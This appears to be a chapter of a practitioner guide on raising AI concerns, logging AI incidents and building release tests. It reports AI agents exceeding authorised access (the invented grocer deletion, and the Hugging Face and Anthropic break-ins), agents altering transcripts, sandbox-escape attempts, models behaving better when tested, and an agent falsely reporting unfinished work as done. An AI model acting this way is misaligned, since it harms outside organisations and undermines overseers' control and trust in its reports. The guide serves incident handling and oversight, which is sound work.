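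Management researchers use "issue selling" to mean drawing senior people's attention to a problem and getting them to act on it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization* summarises a 2001 study in which 42 middle managers at a non-profit hospital described successful and failed attempts. The managers packaged an issue, for example by connecting it to another goal, and involved colleagues and superiors. They also thought about process, including which channel to use, when to persist and how much to learn before speaking.

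Allies can contribute their knowledge as well as their support. Dave, one of the staff Ali and colleagues interviewed, tried to find out who on a product team had the most influence. He then worked with the team's manager and an engineer to decide who should attend when he presented his results. In the triage example, a senior nurse would be a valuable ally because she could say whether the check is workable and might find a mistake in the memo before the director does.

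*Seven steps to selling your idea to the boss*, the University of Michigan's summary of work by the management scholars Susan Ashford and James Detert, includes waiting for the right moment among its tactics. This needs care when people could get hurt. An evaluator can avoid raising a concern while the director is presenting to investors, but she can't wait for a calmer quarter if the model launches on Monday.

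It also helps if the boss can change a decision without losing face. Ashford and Detert, in *Get the Boss to Buy In*, describe an engineering manager who wanted to replace a gas-cleaning system with a safer and cheaper one. His boss had chosen the existing system only a year before. The manager mentioned that user reviews of the newer technology had only become available in recent months, so nobody had to admit to a bad decision. The evaluator could likewise point out, if it is true, that the 60 cases arrived after the director approved the design.

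The tactic reported most often in research on responsible-AI staff is linking a concern to a goal the company already has. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners from 13 companies about what had persuaded their employers to take responsible AI seriously. When a chief executive wrote to staff about rigour and quality, one participant could present responsible AI as an example of both. Another told a team seeking as much data as possible that people would share more with a system they understood. Kate, whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams, and instead told them she was there to help them make a better product.

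Researchers and practitioners disagree about whether to present a problem as a threat. Ashford and Detert advise framing an issue as a positive opportunity, according to the University of Michigan's summary. But all 16 people Wang and colleagues interviewed named publicity, especially fear of bad press, as a major motive for their companies, and one said that pointing to other companies' failures had worked best. They probably differ because Ashford and Detert's advice covers any idea a middle manager might have, and it would be odd to present missed strokes as an opportunity. Fear can also backfire. One participant's company was so afraid of criticism that it avoided any responsible-AI work that outsiders could see. A warning is therefore safer with a specific remedy, so that the manager can act on the problem instead of keeping quiet about it.

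Persuasion gets easier with practice and a good reputation. *Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time* follows a group at a high-tech manufacturer who spent six years bringing environmental considerations into the design of new manufacturing processes. They changed their methods as they learned from earlier attempts and built up assets they could use. One of the people Wang and colleagues interviewed similarly found that resistant colleagues warmed to someone who had long been thoughtful and easy to work with. A newcomer can borrow some of this credibility by asking a respected colleague to check her evidence and present it with her.

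These tactics are sensible advice from experienced people, but the evidence for them is modest and does not show how much difference each one makes. The hospital managers were recalling past events at a single organisation, and Wang and colleagues asked only about successes, so nobody knows how often the same tactics failed. Ashford says that managers who use the seven tactics succeed more than those who don't, but influential managers may use them more and succeed more often regardless. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two included controlled experiments.

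### Business framing and its critics

Business framing means presenting a harm as a risk to the company, such as lost customers, a fine or a scandal. Practitioners often turn to it after a concern has been refused. Olson and colleagues cite earlier research in which employees whose ethical concerns had been dismissed recast them as financial or reputational risks, or put less effort into their work. Some practitioners see little alternative, and one participant told Wang and colleagues that he didn't think any company would care much about responsible AI "until it starts hurting their wallets".

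Critics object that this approach leaves out any harm that does not affect the firm. If fraudsters use the voice-copying tool to rob elderly people, the victims are not customers and may never learn which company's software was used. If an engineer argues only from reputation, the director can reply that nobody will trace the fraud to the company. That reply would answer the engineer's argument without addressing the harm to the victims.

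Deng and colleagues found versions of this objection across their review. Some companies had adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations, and others followed ethical practices only when it suited their business. Practitioners in many of the studies said that profit-based arguments tended to produce superficial compliance. A purely financial argument can also favour launching despite a known harm, if a month's delay costs more than the likely fine.

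Staff can raise a concern in moral terms and still be effective. *The money or the morals?* (Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, 2019) reports three field surveys and an experiment with written scenarios. Moral language had the most influence on managers, especially when employees tied it to the organisation's own values or mission, although employees commonly believe that economic language works best. It seemed to work because managers expected to feel guilty if they did nothing, rather than because it inspired them.

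This evidence has limits for AI work. According to the University of Michigan's *Fostering social change at work takes more than money*, the issues included protecting the environment, expanding health care and curbing poverty, and one sign of success was that a manager spent time on the issue. A manager may be more willing to spend time on a good cause than a product director is to delay a launch. Still, the findings show that a moral argument is not naive, and one practitioner Wang and colleagues interviewed also found that appeals to people's morals often worked.

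Kate's habit of avoiding the word "ethics" is compatible with this. "Someone having a stroke will wait two hours because her English is poor" is a moral argument without abstract terms. The evaluator could add that the hospital group has promised equal care to all its patients, which is both a value and a business commitment.

A practical compromise is to state the harm first and the business reason second. The writer can then check the memo by rereading it without the business reason. If the request no longer makes sense, it depends entirely on the company's interest, and the concern will disappear as soon as that interest changes. The triage memo would pass this check because it contains no business reason.

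Legal duties and customers' demands are also business reasons, but they make it harder for a manager to accept the harm for the sake of some other business benefit. A bank that must explain its lending decisions cannot stop because explaining them has become unprofitable. Deng and colleagues found that citing regulation, including laws not yet in force, was a powerful way to win support, particularly in companies with an established legal department. Regulation does not help the engineer with the voice-copying tool if the law allows what her company is doing.

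### When nobody can put a number on the harm

The voice-copying tool is harder to argue about than the triage model because nobody has a count of the victims. The product hasn't launched, and fraudsters don't disclose how they make their calls. If the engineer made up a probability, such as 3%, people would discuss that number instead of the fraud.

She can usually test part of the story. With a colleague's permission, she could take 30 seconds of his voice from a public video, tick the consent box and produce a fake recording of him asking for money. This would show how long the misuse takes and that nothing in the product prevents it. It wouldn't show how often such misuse would happen, and she should say so.

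Cases from elsewhere can supply some of the missing evidence. Several of the practitioners Wang and colleagues interviewed kept a list of other companies' public failures to use when raising concerns, and a few used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. If fraudsters have misused a similar tool, the engineer working on the voice-copying tool can explain which features the two tools share. Three of the practitioners found it effective to combine a number with a story about a user's experience. She has only the story, so its details matter more.

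In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied what makes such a story hold people's attention. They first observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation, where many data scientists treated responsible AI as paperwork that had little to do with their own models. The researchers then used language models to write short scenarios that were concrete, severe, surprising and relevant to a person's own product. In one, a maintenance system keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessibility lift because it has learned that hardly anyone uses it, until the one employee who depends on the lift is trapped for hours.

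In a trial with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm. The trial measured attention and reflection, but did not test whether anyone changed a product. But a story chosen because it is severe and surprising can make a rare event seem likely, and a manager who later feels manipulated may distrust the next concern. The engineer should call her story a scenario and give her reason for believing each step.

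She can then base her request on what is known. The harm would be serious and hard to undo, since fraud victims seldom recover all their money. A real consent check, in which the speaker reads out a random sentence, would take perhaps two weeks to build. The director can weigh those two weeks against the harm without knowing how many people it would affect. If the quickest effective safeguard took a year to build, the same story would be a weaker argument for it, and she might do better to request a limited trial with known customers.

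The director may ask for proof of real-life harm, as the company where James interned did. The engineer can then ask what evidence would change the decision, who would collect it and when. Sometimes there is a good answer, such as a month's trial in which staff check every recording. But if the only possible evidence is a report from a victim, waiting for it means letting the first frauds happen, and the director should understand that before deciding.

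Sometimes no safeguard is enough. Several of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described a problem where the solution was to leave AI out of the feature altogether. An engineer who believes this should say so, even if she expects to lose, because asking for a small fix implies that it would settle her concern. She can then add her second choice: "I recommend that we don't release this. If we do, we should limit it to people copying their own voices." If the director releases it without limits, the launch record can include both recommendations, the director's reason and an agreement to reconsider after the first report of fraud.

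## Recording AI incidents and near misses

An incident record is a short written account of one event, kept where colleagues can find it. Near misses belong in the same log as incidents because they reveal the same faults before anyone gets hurt.

### Starting a log

An engineer can start a log for her own team without waiting for a company policy. A shared spreadsheet is enough at first. If the company tracks outages or security incidents, she can instead ask for an "AI involved" label in that system, because its tickets already have owners and people on call.

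The team then has to agree on what triggers an entry. A workable rule is to write one whenever an AI system harmed somebody or did something nobody had authorised, or would have done so if a person, a safeguard or luck had not prevented it. "Anything concerning" would be too vague a rule, and "serious harm" would leave out most of the useful warnings. People should also record any alert they investigated and dismissed, with their reason, in case they were wrong.

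If the reporting form takes 20 minutes, people will complete it only for events that everyone already knows about. The person reporting should only have to say what the system was doing, what happened, how they noticed and whether anyone is still at risk. Whoever runs the log can add the rest.

The engineer can record her own mistakes first, so that colleagues don't read an entry as an accusation. Somebody should reply to every report within a few days, even if only to explain why the team won't act on it. Telling the team about the first fix that came out of the log also helps.

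Triage means deciding which entries need attention first. One named person reads new entries each working day, checks whether anyone is still in danger, decides whether to stop the system and assigns an owner. The severity level guides these decisions. Many companies have their own scale, and some give the worst events the lowest number. A simple version is:

| Level | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
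| 1 | No harm, or a nuisance that staff can undo | Discuss at the weekly meeting |
| 2 | Limited harm that staff can undo, such as a wrong bill | Assign an owner the same day |
| 3 | Serious harm to someone, or harm that nobody can fully undo | Stop the system and call a senior manager |
| 4 | A death, or serious harm to many people | As for level 3, and call the legal team at once |

Each entry needs two ratings, one for the harm that occurred and one for the harm that could plausibly have occurred. The higher rating should determine the response. Otherwise every near miss would be rated level 1, even one that nearly killed someone.

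### A worked record: the deleted rows

In this invented example, an engineer at an online grocer asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, to remove test accounts from a practice database. The agent also deletes rows from a delivery-slot table that several teams share. An engineer restores the rows 40 minutes later, and no customer is affected.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Coding agent 4.1, with the settings of 2 September |
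| Task | Remove test accounts from the practice database |
| Permissions | The instructions covered only the practice database, but the agent's login could also change shared tables |
| What happened | On Tuesday 8 September at 10:12, the agent deleted 3,140 rows from the delivery table. An engineer restored them from a backup at 10:52 |
| How someone noticed | An analyst saw a chart drop at 10:20. There was no automatic alert |
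| Harm | No customer affected, as far as we know. Two engineers lost an hour each |
| Severity | Actual 1, potential 2. The website copies this table at noon, so customers could have lost booked deliveries |
| Classification | Incident |
| Owner | Head of data platform |
| Fix | Give the agent a login that works only on the practice database, and add an alert for large deletions |
| Date closed | Still open |

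The event is an incident because the agent acted outside its permitted limits. Its login allowed the deletion, but nobody had authorised it to touch the shared delivery table. If the task had included that table and the agent had misjudged which rows were out of date, it would have stayed within its limits without harming anyone, and the event would be a near miss. The OECD would probably call both versions hazards.

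Despite the quick recovery, the team has good reason to keep the entry open beyond that afternoon. They found the problem only because an analyst happened to be looking at a chart. If she had looked after lunch, the website would already have copied the gap. Staff may also have changed some delivery slots between 10:12 and 10:52, and the backup would not contain those changes, so the finding "no customer affected" is provisional until somebody checks.

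### Blameless review and follow-up

In a blameless review, reviewers look for the conditions that let an event happen and assume that the people involved acted reasonably given what they knew. The practice builds on older ideas from aviation and medicine. John Allspaw, then an engineer at the online marketplace Etsy, helped popularise it among software companies in 2012.

At the grocer, a blameless reviewer would ask why that login had seemed the right one to give the agent, rather than who was to blame for the choice. The engineer might explain that she copied the settings from an earlier project, and that the set-up page offered no option with narrower access. Warning her would fix very little, because the next engineer would probably do the same.

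Critics worry that nobody is accountable after a blameless review. The usual answer is that the review assigns every fix to a named person with a due date, and passes evidence of deliberate misconduct to investigators. Staff also have to believe that they won't be blamed. If a manager later quotes the review in someone's performance rating, staff will say less at the next one. In Edmondson's hospital study, units with more open leaders recorded more errors, which suggests how many errors can go unrecorded when staff don't feel safe reporting them.

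Restricting a login so that it cannot reach the shared table is a stronger fix than emailing engineers to be careful, because it works even if an engineer has never heard of the incident. The owner should close the entry only after someone has tried the same deletion in a safe copy and confirmed that it is blocked. If the company accepts the risk instead, the entry should record who made that decision and why. A monthly list of overdue fixes shows managers which ones to follow up.

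### How AI laboratories noticed and handled incidents in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company followed up on unwanted actions by an internal model that could work alone for long periods. Monitoring revealed these actions while staff were using the model, and earlier tests had not captured them. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and replayed a small set of past cases with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

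That judgement is open to question. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, but the command timed out and nothing happened. If the scale counted potential harm, the rating would depend on what else was running on the machine. OpenAI also noted that a replayed model does not always repeat its earlier action, which makes a clean replay weaker evidence than it appears.

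OpenAI's agents were taking cybersecurity tests when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had received warnings for about six weeks before the worst of the incident. The following dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

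| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unapproved message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 4 to 8 July | Heavy agent activity brought down an internal software server | OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the server and resumed testing |
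| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI had not yet connected it to its own agents |
| 19 to 21 July | An alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests, made the connection on 20 July, notified Hugging Face and disclosed its role |

A shared log might have helped the people handling the July outage find the observation from May. It might not have changed the decision in June, when on-call staff knew about the alert and let the test continue. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

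OpenAI also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may benefit from hindsight, because OpenAI had learned from the investigation which behaviour to look for.

Three outsiders examined some of the records for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but invited the reviewers back and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The review did not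 cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes, so it is good evidence of what the agents did but not of whether the fixes will work.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the search on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day after seeing signs of a problem. By the next day they had identified three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic sent notifications on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed.

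The earliest incident dated from April, so the evidence had been in the stored transcripts for about three months. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar argued that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, partly explains the delay. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its new monitor for evaluations blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person.

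An alert's usefulness still depends on how people respond to it. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed genuine warnings as false positives. The warnings were about flawed training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. In a follow-up, it acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe, and said it had added tests for the same behaviour.

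OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, less than a month after it announced its new rules. *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shut-off failed, and the training run continued for another two and a half hours before engineers stopped it by hand. A log that recorded only the time of acknowledgement would make this response look much better than it was. Tom's Hardware also reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify an Australian government agency of a breach by its agents, so a record should include when affected outsiders were told.

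### What logs must keep, and the limits of privacy

An incident record is a summary that people write. Behind it there should be automatic logs detailed enough for someone else to reconstruct the event. For an AI agent, they should include:

- the exact version of the model and its settings;
- the instructions it received;
- the tools and logins it could use;
- each action and result in order, with the time;
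- any human approval;
- every alert, with the name of whoever responded and the decision they made.

Repairing a system can destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt its server in July, it wiped the agents' message board before it understood the board's significance. A team should copy the affected system before repairing it, unless the delay would put people in danger.

Logs need protection from the system they describe. METR found that agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The reviewers also had to reconstruct some timestamps, and their data missed a small fraction of the activity. It is safer to send logs immediately to a separate store where the agent cannot change or delete them.

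Detailed logs can endanger people because they may contain customers' messages, medical details or passwords. EU data protection law requires companies to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. The team can set a deletion date for the log, restrict who may read it and postpone deletion only for runs under investigation. The incident record can refer to "customer record 4471" without copying the record. It should identify anyone who made a mistake by role rather than name, and the team should keep the reporter's identity in a separate file.

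### Public formats for AI incidents

A company's log will be more useful to outsiders if it resembles the formats they use. In 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, which has 29 criteria, most of them optional. Like the grocer's record, the framework covers what happened, when, which system was involved, and the type and severity of harm. It also includes details that a small team might leave out, such as the industry, the groups of people affected and the data behind the model. Fields such as the agent's login, the owner of the fix and the closing date matter mainly inside the company.

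The OECD also runs a monitor that collects incidents from news reports. Its entries include a reason for classifying an event as an incident or a hazard. In the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the reason is that a malfunction led directly to unauthorised access. A one-line reason would be worth adding to internal records too, so that later readers can tell whether two teams classified similar events differently.

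The AI Incident Database groups public accounts of the same event. Incident 1633, for example, is dated 26 July 2026 and has a named editor and four linked reports, including a Reuters article and an account from the UK's AI Security Institute. The database also lists the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and those allegedly harmed. Because it relies on public sources, it will seldom include an event like the deleted rows, which nobody outside the company heard about, and it cannot be used to measure how often something goes wrong.

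### Why counts mislead

Organisations count different things when they record AI incidents, so their totals cannot be used to rank them by safety. Anthropic described six test runs as three incidents. The AI Security Institute documented 19 "actions" by two models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI treated the conduct of hundreds of agents as one incident.

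Even a single company's counts can mislead, because staff may report more events when reporting becomes easier. Suppose the grocer's staff report 4 events in 10,000 agent runs during the spring, or 0.4 per thousand. In June the company introduces a simpler form, and over the summer staff report 19 events in 20,000 runs, or 0.95 per thousand. A director might conclude that the agents have become more than twice as dangerous.

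Part of the rise could be chance. If the underlying rate of reports had stayed the same, 23 reports would lean at least this heavily towards the summer about 8% of the time. If the rise is real, there are still two possible causes, because

reports per thousand runs = events per thousand runs × share of events that staff report.

The simpler form could have led staff to report a larger share of events while the agents behaved exactly as before. The report count alone is not enough to tell this apart from worse behaviour.

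A fixed audit sample can. Reviewers examine the same number of randomly chosen runs in each period, whether or not anyone reported a problem, and apply the same definition of an event. Suppose they check 5,000 runs from the spring and find 15 events, or 3 per thousand. The summer sample could then point either way:

| Result of the summer audit | Events per thousand runs | Share reported in spring | Share reported in summer | Likely explanation |
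|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 events in 5,000 runs | 3 | 13% | 32% | Better reporting |
| 35 events in 5,000 runs | 7 | 13% | 14% | Worse behaviour |

The sample has to be large because events are rare. The 95% Wilson interval is about 1.8 to 4.9 events per thousand runs for 15 events in 5,000 runs, and 5.0 to 9.7 for 35 events. With 500 runs in each sample, the reviewers would expect one or two events in the spring and could learn almost nothing from the comparison.

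Reading 5,000 runs at two minutes each would take about 167 hours. An automated monitor can do the first pass if people also check some of the runs it does not flag. Using the same version of the monitor for both periods prevents an improvement in the monitor from looking like a decline in the agents. The number of runs doubled over the summer, perhaps because staff started giving the agents harder work, so the team should also compare similar tasks.

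In September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating a much larger number of security incidents, in the tens of thousands. According to News' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), which relayed the report, the total included failed attempts. Some of the testing resembled red-teaming, in which a company deliberately tries to make its model misbehave. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm.

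The count had no clear denominator. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* (2026) points out that laboratories run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so a small failure rate can produce a very large total. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, though Anthropic stressed that the task was otherwise impossible. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. The September figure therefore does not establish that models were getting worse, but it does suggest that the laboratories had far more events to triage than the public had heard about, and a few of them could be very serious.

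### What near-miss reporting did in aviation and medicine

In December 1974, a TWA airliner on its way to Washington's Dulles airport crashed into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it, and United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

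The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has collected reports of aviation incidents and near misses since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but the space agency NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA's analysts read each report, contact the reporter if they need more detail and then remove anything that could identify the reporter. They alert people who can correct urgent hazards and publish lessons for everyone else.

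Reporters also get limited protection from punishment. If a pilot files a report within ten days of an accidental violation, the FAA will generally not fine her or suspend her licence. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

Pilots, controllers and others have sent ASRS well over 1.5 million reports, so confidential reporting can win people's trust. Its effect on accidents is much harder to measure, because training and equipment also improved over the decades in which flying became far safer. After the 1974 crash, for instance, the FAA required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. ASRS cautions that its reports are voluntary and cannot be used to measure how common a problem is.

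Medicine has better evidence on how many incidents go unreported. *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital* (Sari et al., 2007) compared staff reports with a review of the case notes from 1,006 admissions to an English hospital. The two methods together found 324 incidents. Staff had reported only 17% of these, and only 5% of the admissions in which a patient came to harm. But about 7% of the incidents appeared only in staff reports, so reviewing notes could not replace staff reporting.

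Incident reporting can lead to a change that saves lives. Serious Hazards of Transfusion, a confidential British scheme, collected reports of a dangerous lung reaction to donated blood and linked many cases to plasma from female donors. In late 2003 the English blood service began to favour male donors for plasma, and reported cases and deaths then fell. That fall is stronger evidence that reporting works than a rising number of reports would be, though most of the reports concerned actual harm rather than near misses.

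The safety researcher Carl Macrae argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health services had copied the wrong part of aviation's system, collecting huge numbers of reports but investigating too few of them. An AI company could easily make the same mistake with an automated monitor that creates thousands of entries a week.

A company's internal log also lacks the independence of ASRS, because the reporter works for the people who read it. Having someone outside the reporter's management line remove names partly makes up for this, but in a team of four, everyone may still guess who wrote the entry.

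### Legal deadlines for reporting incidents

Companies, not individual engineers, are legally responsible for reporting incidents. But the deadline usually runs from when the company discovers or becomes aware of the incident, so the log should record that time and staff should call the legal team early.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
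| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of the most capable models | "Without undue delay" after a serious incident |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Providers of systems for uses such as hiring or medical devices | 15 days in general, 10 for a death, and 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Companies that decide how to use personal data | 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |

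SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and also protects some employees who raise concerns, defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers death or injury from a loss of control over a model or from tampering with or theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers send the 15-day report to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the 24-hour warning to an authority that can respond, such as the police. An incident like the one involving Hugging Face, with no known injuries, would probably have to qualify under the deception category, and lawyers could disagree about whether it did.

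For the most capable models, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Companies that sign it agree to send a first report within 2 days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

Most companies do not yet have to meet the deadlines for high-risk systems, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A company that only uses a high-risk system will then have to tell the provider immediately about a serious incident, and then tell the authorities.

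The grocer would not have to report the deleted rows under SB 53 or the AI Act. But if the delivery table contained customers' names and addresses, losing access to it for 40 minutes could count as a personal data breach. The company would probably not need to notify the regulator, because the loss was short and unlikely to put anyone at risk, but EU data protection law would still require it to document the breach.

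## Building safety checks into development and release

A concern that a company has dealt with can return with the next version of the system. Suppose the hospital group agrees that nurses will check the triage model's answers for patients who aren't native speakers. Six months later the developers retrain the model, the evaluator has changed jobs, and nobody remembers why the nurses were checking. If the evaluator's test runs before every release, the new team will see the miss rate even if they don't know about her concern. An incident log can help a team decide which failures to test for before every release.

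### The main kinds of check

| Check | What it is | What somebody has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Release gate | A point that a system may not pass until it has met stated checks and a named person has signed | Produce the results before launch, and stop if they are missing |
| Sign-off | A named person's recorded approval | Read the results and answer for the decision |
| Checklist | A list of questions or tasks for one stage of work | Answer every question, including the awkward ones |
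| Datasheet | A description of how people made a dataset and what it is fit for | Find out where the data came from and who is missing from it |
| Model card | A short description of a model's intended uses, limits and test results | Report results for separate groups, and name uses to avoid |
| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use | State a claim about safety and defend it against objections |

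Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in *Datasheets for Datasets*, and Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Neither document can stop a release by itself. A model card could report that a triage model misses 15% of urgent cases in one group and 5% in another, and the product director could still launch it. The card has more effect when someone must sign a statement that the gap is acceptable before the model can be released.

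Checklists require few resources, but their design matters. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020) describes how Madaio and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design one for fairness. The practitioners thought a checklist could turn individuals' improvised efforts into a normal part of the job. They also worried that colleagues would tick the boxes without thinking, so they wanted questions that start a discussion when the team already meets. The study recorded what practitioners wanted from a checklist but did not test whether products became fairer.

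Engineers who write a checklist alone may leave things out. *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) drew on 21 interviews, apparently the same ones that Sanderson and colleagues analysed. Nineteen interviewees talked about reliability and safety, but only eight talked about contestability (giving people a way to challenge what a system decides about them), which a nurse or a patient would probably have raised sooner.

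Lu and colleagues also found that teams tended to assess risk once and then forget about it, which doesn't suit a system that changes as it learns from new data. Teams either left out requirements for responsible AI or wrote them as broad aims that nobody could verify. In response, the researchers proposed "patterns", or reusable solutions to common problems, to turn principles into specific steps at each stage of development. Most of the interviewees worked on research projects at one institute, so commercial teams may have different habits.

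### Adding an alignment test to a release pipeline

A release pipeline is the series of automated steps that takes new software from an engineer's computer to its users. Suppose the online grocer's engineers notice that their coding agent sometimes reports unfinished work as done. They want to catch this problem in each new version of the agent before they adopt it.

They need to define the failure clearly enough that two people would apply the definition in the same way. A workable definition is "the agent's final message says the task is complete when at least one requested step is not". A message such as "I finished everything except the last check, which I couldn't run" would pass.

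The team then writes 300 tasks that the agent cannot finish, for example because a file it needs doesn't exist or its login has expired. A script compares the agent's final message with the state of the files, and two engineers check a sample of the script's verdicts. The team also includes 100 tasks that the agent can finish, because an agent that always reported "unfinished" would get a perfect score on the other 300.

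The test set stays fixed so that the team can compare versions of the agent. Nobody uses it to train the agent or adjust its instructions, because a good score would then show only that the agent had been tuned to those tasks. The best tasks come from real failures. OpenAI found that when a model improved on tests built from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in use, although no one outside the company has confirmed this.

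The threshold requires some arithmetic. If the agent's true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest p for which this chance is still 5% is

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

By the rule of three, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval after n runs with no failures is about 3/n. Here that is 3/300, or 1%. If the agent is given 500 impossible tasks a month, a perfect test result is still compatible with about five false reports in that time. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the team would need 3,000 runs without a failure.

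A rule of "no failures in 300 runs" will also reject some good versions:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing with no failures in 300 runs |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.2% | 55% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

A version that fails once in 500 tasks would therefore fail the test almost half the time. The team can accept that, run more tasks, or allow one or two failures and settle for a higher limit. One failure in 300 runs gives an upper limit of about 1.6%, and two give about 2.1%. The right choice depends on how much harm a false report would do. At the grocer, an engineer might lose an hour. In a hospital, a patient could miss her treatment because the system wrongly reported having sent a referral.

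The calculation fails if the runs aren't independent. Thirty tasks repeated ten times each make 300 runs, but if the agent always does the same thing on the same task, the team has only 30 independent results and the upper limit is about 10%. Repeating the whole test until it passes is also misleading. A version with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing on one attempt and a 14% chance of passing at least once in three.

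The 1% figure also doesn't apply to work that differs from the test. Some models can recognise a test and behave better during it. OpenAI has suggested that developers track how often this happens and set a rate at which it would block progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

The test also needs an owner to investigate each failure and replace tasks that have leaked, and a deputy to cover the owner's holidays. If nobody owns a test, engineers tend to switch it off the first time it gives a confusing result.

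Finally, the team decides who may override a failed test. This should not be the person whose performance review depends on the launch date. The grocer chooses its head of engineering, and an entry in the release record might read:

> On 12 October, version 4.2 reported unfinished work as done in 2 of 300 runs. The limit is zero. The supplier stops supporting version 4.1 this week, so the head of engineering released version 4.2 on 14 October, to the data team only. An engineer will check every task that the agent reports as done. This permission ends on 28 October. The test owner disagreed and recommended waiting for a fix.

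The end date prevents a temporary exception from becoming permanent, and the last sentence keeps the objection on record in case the decision goes wrong.

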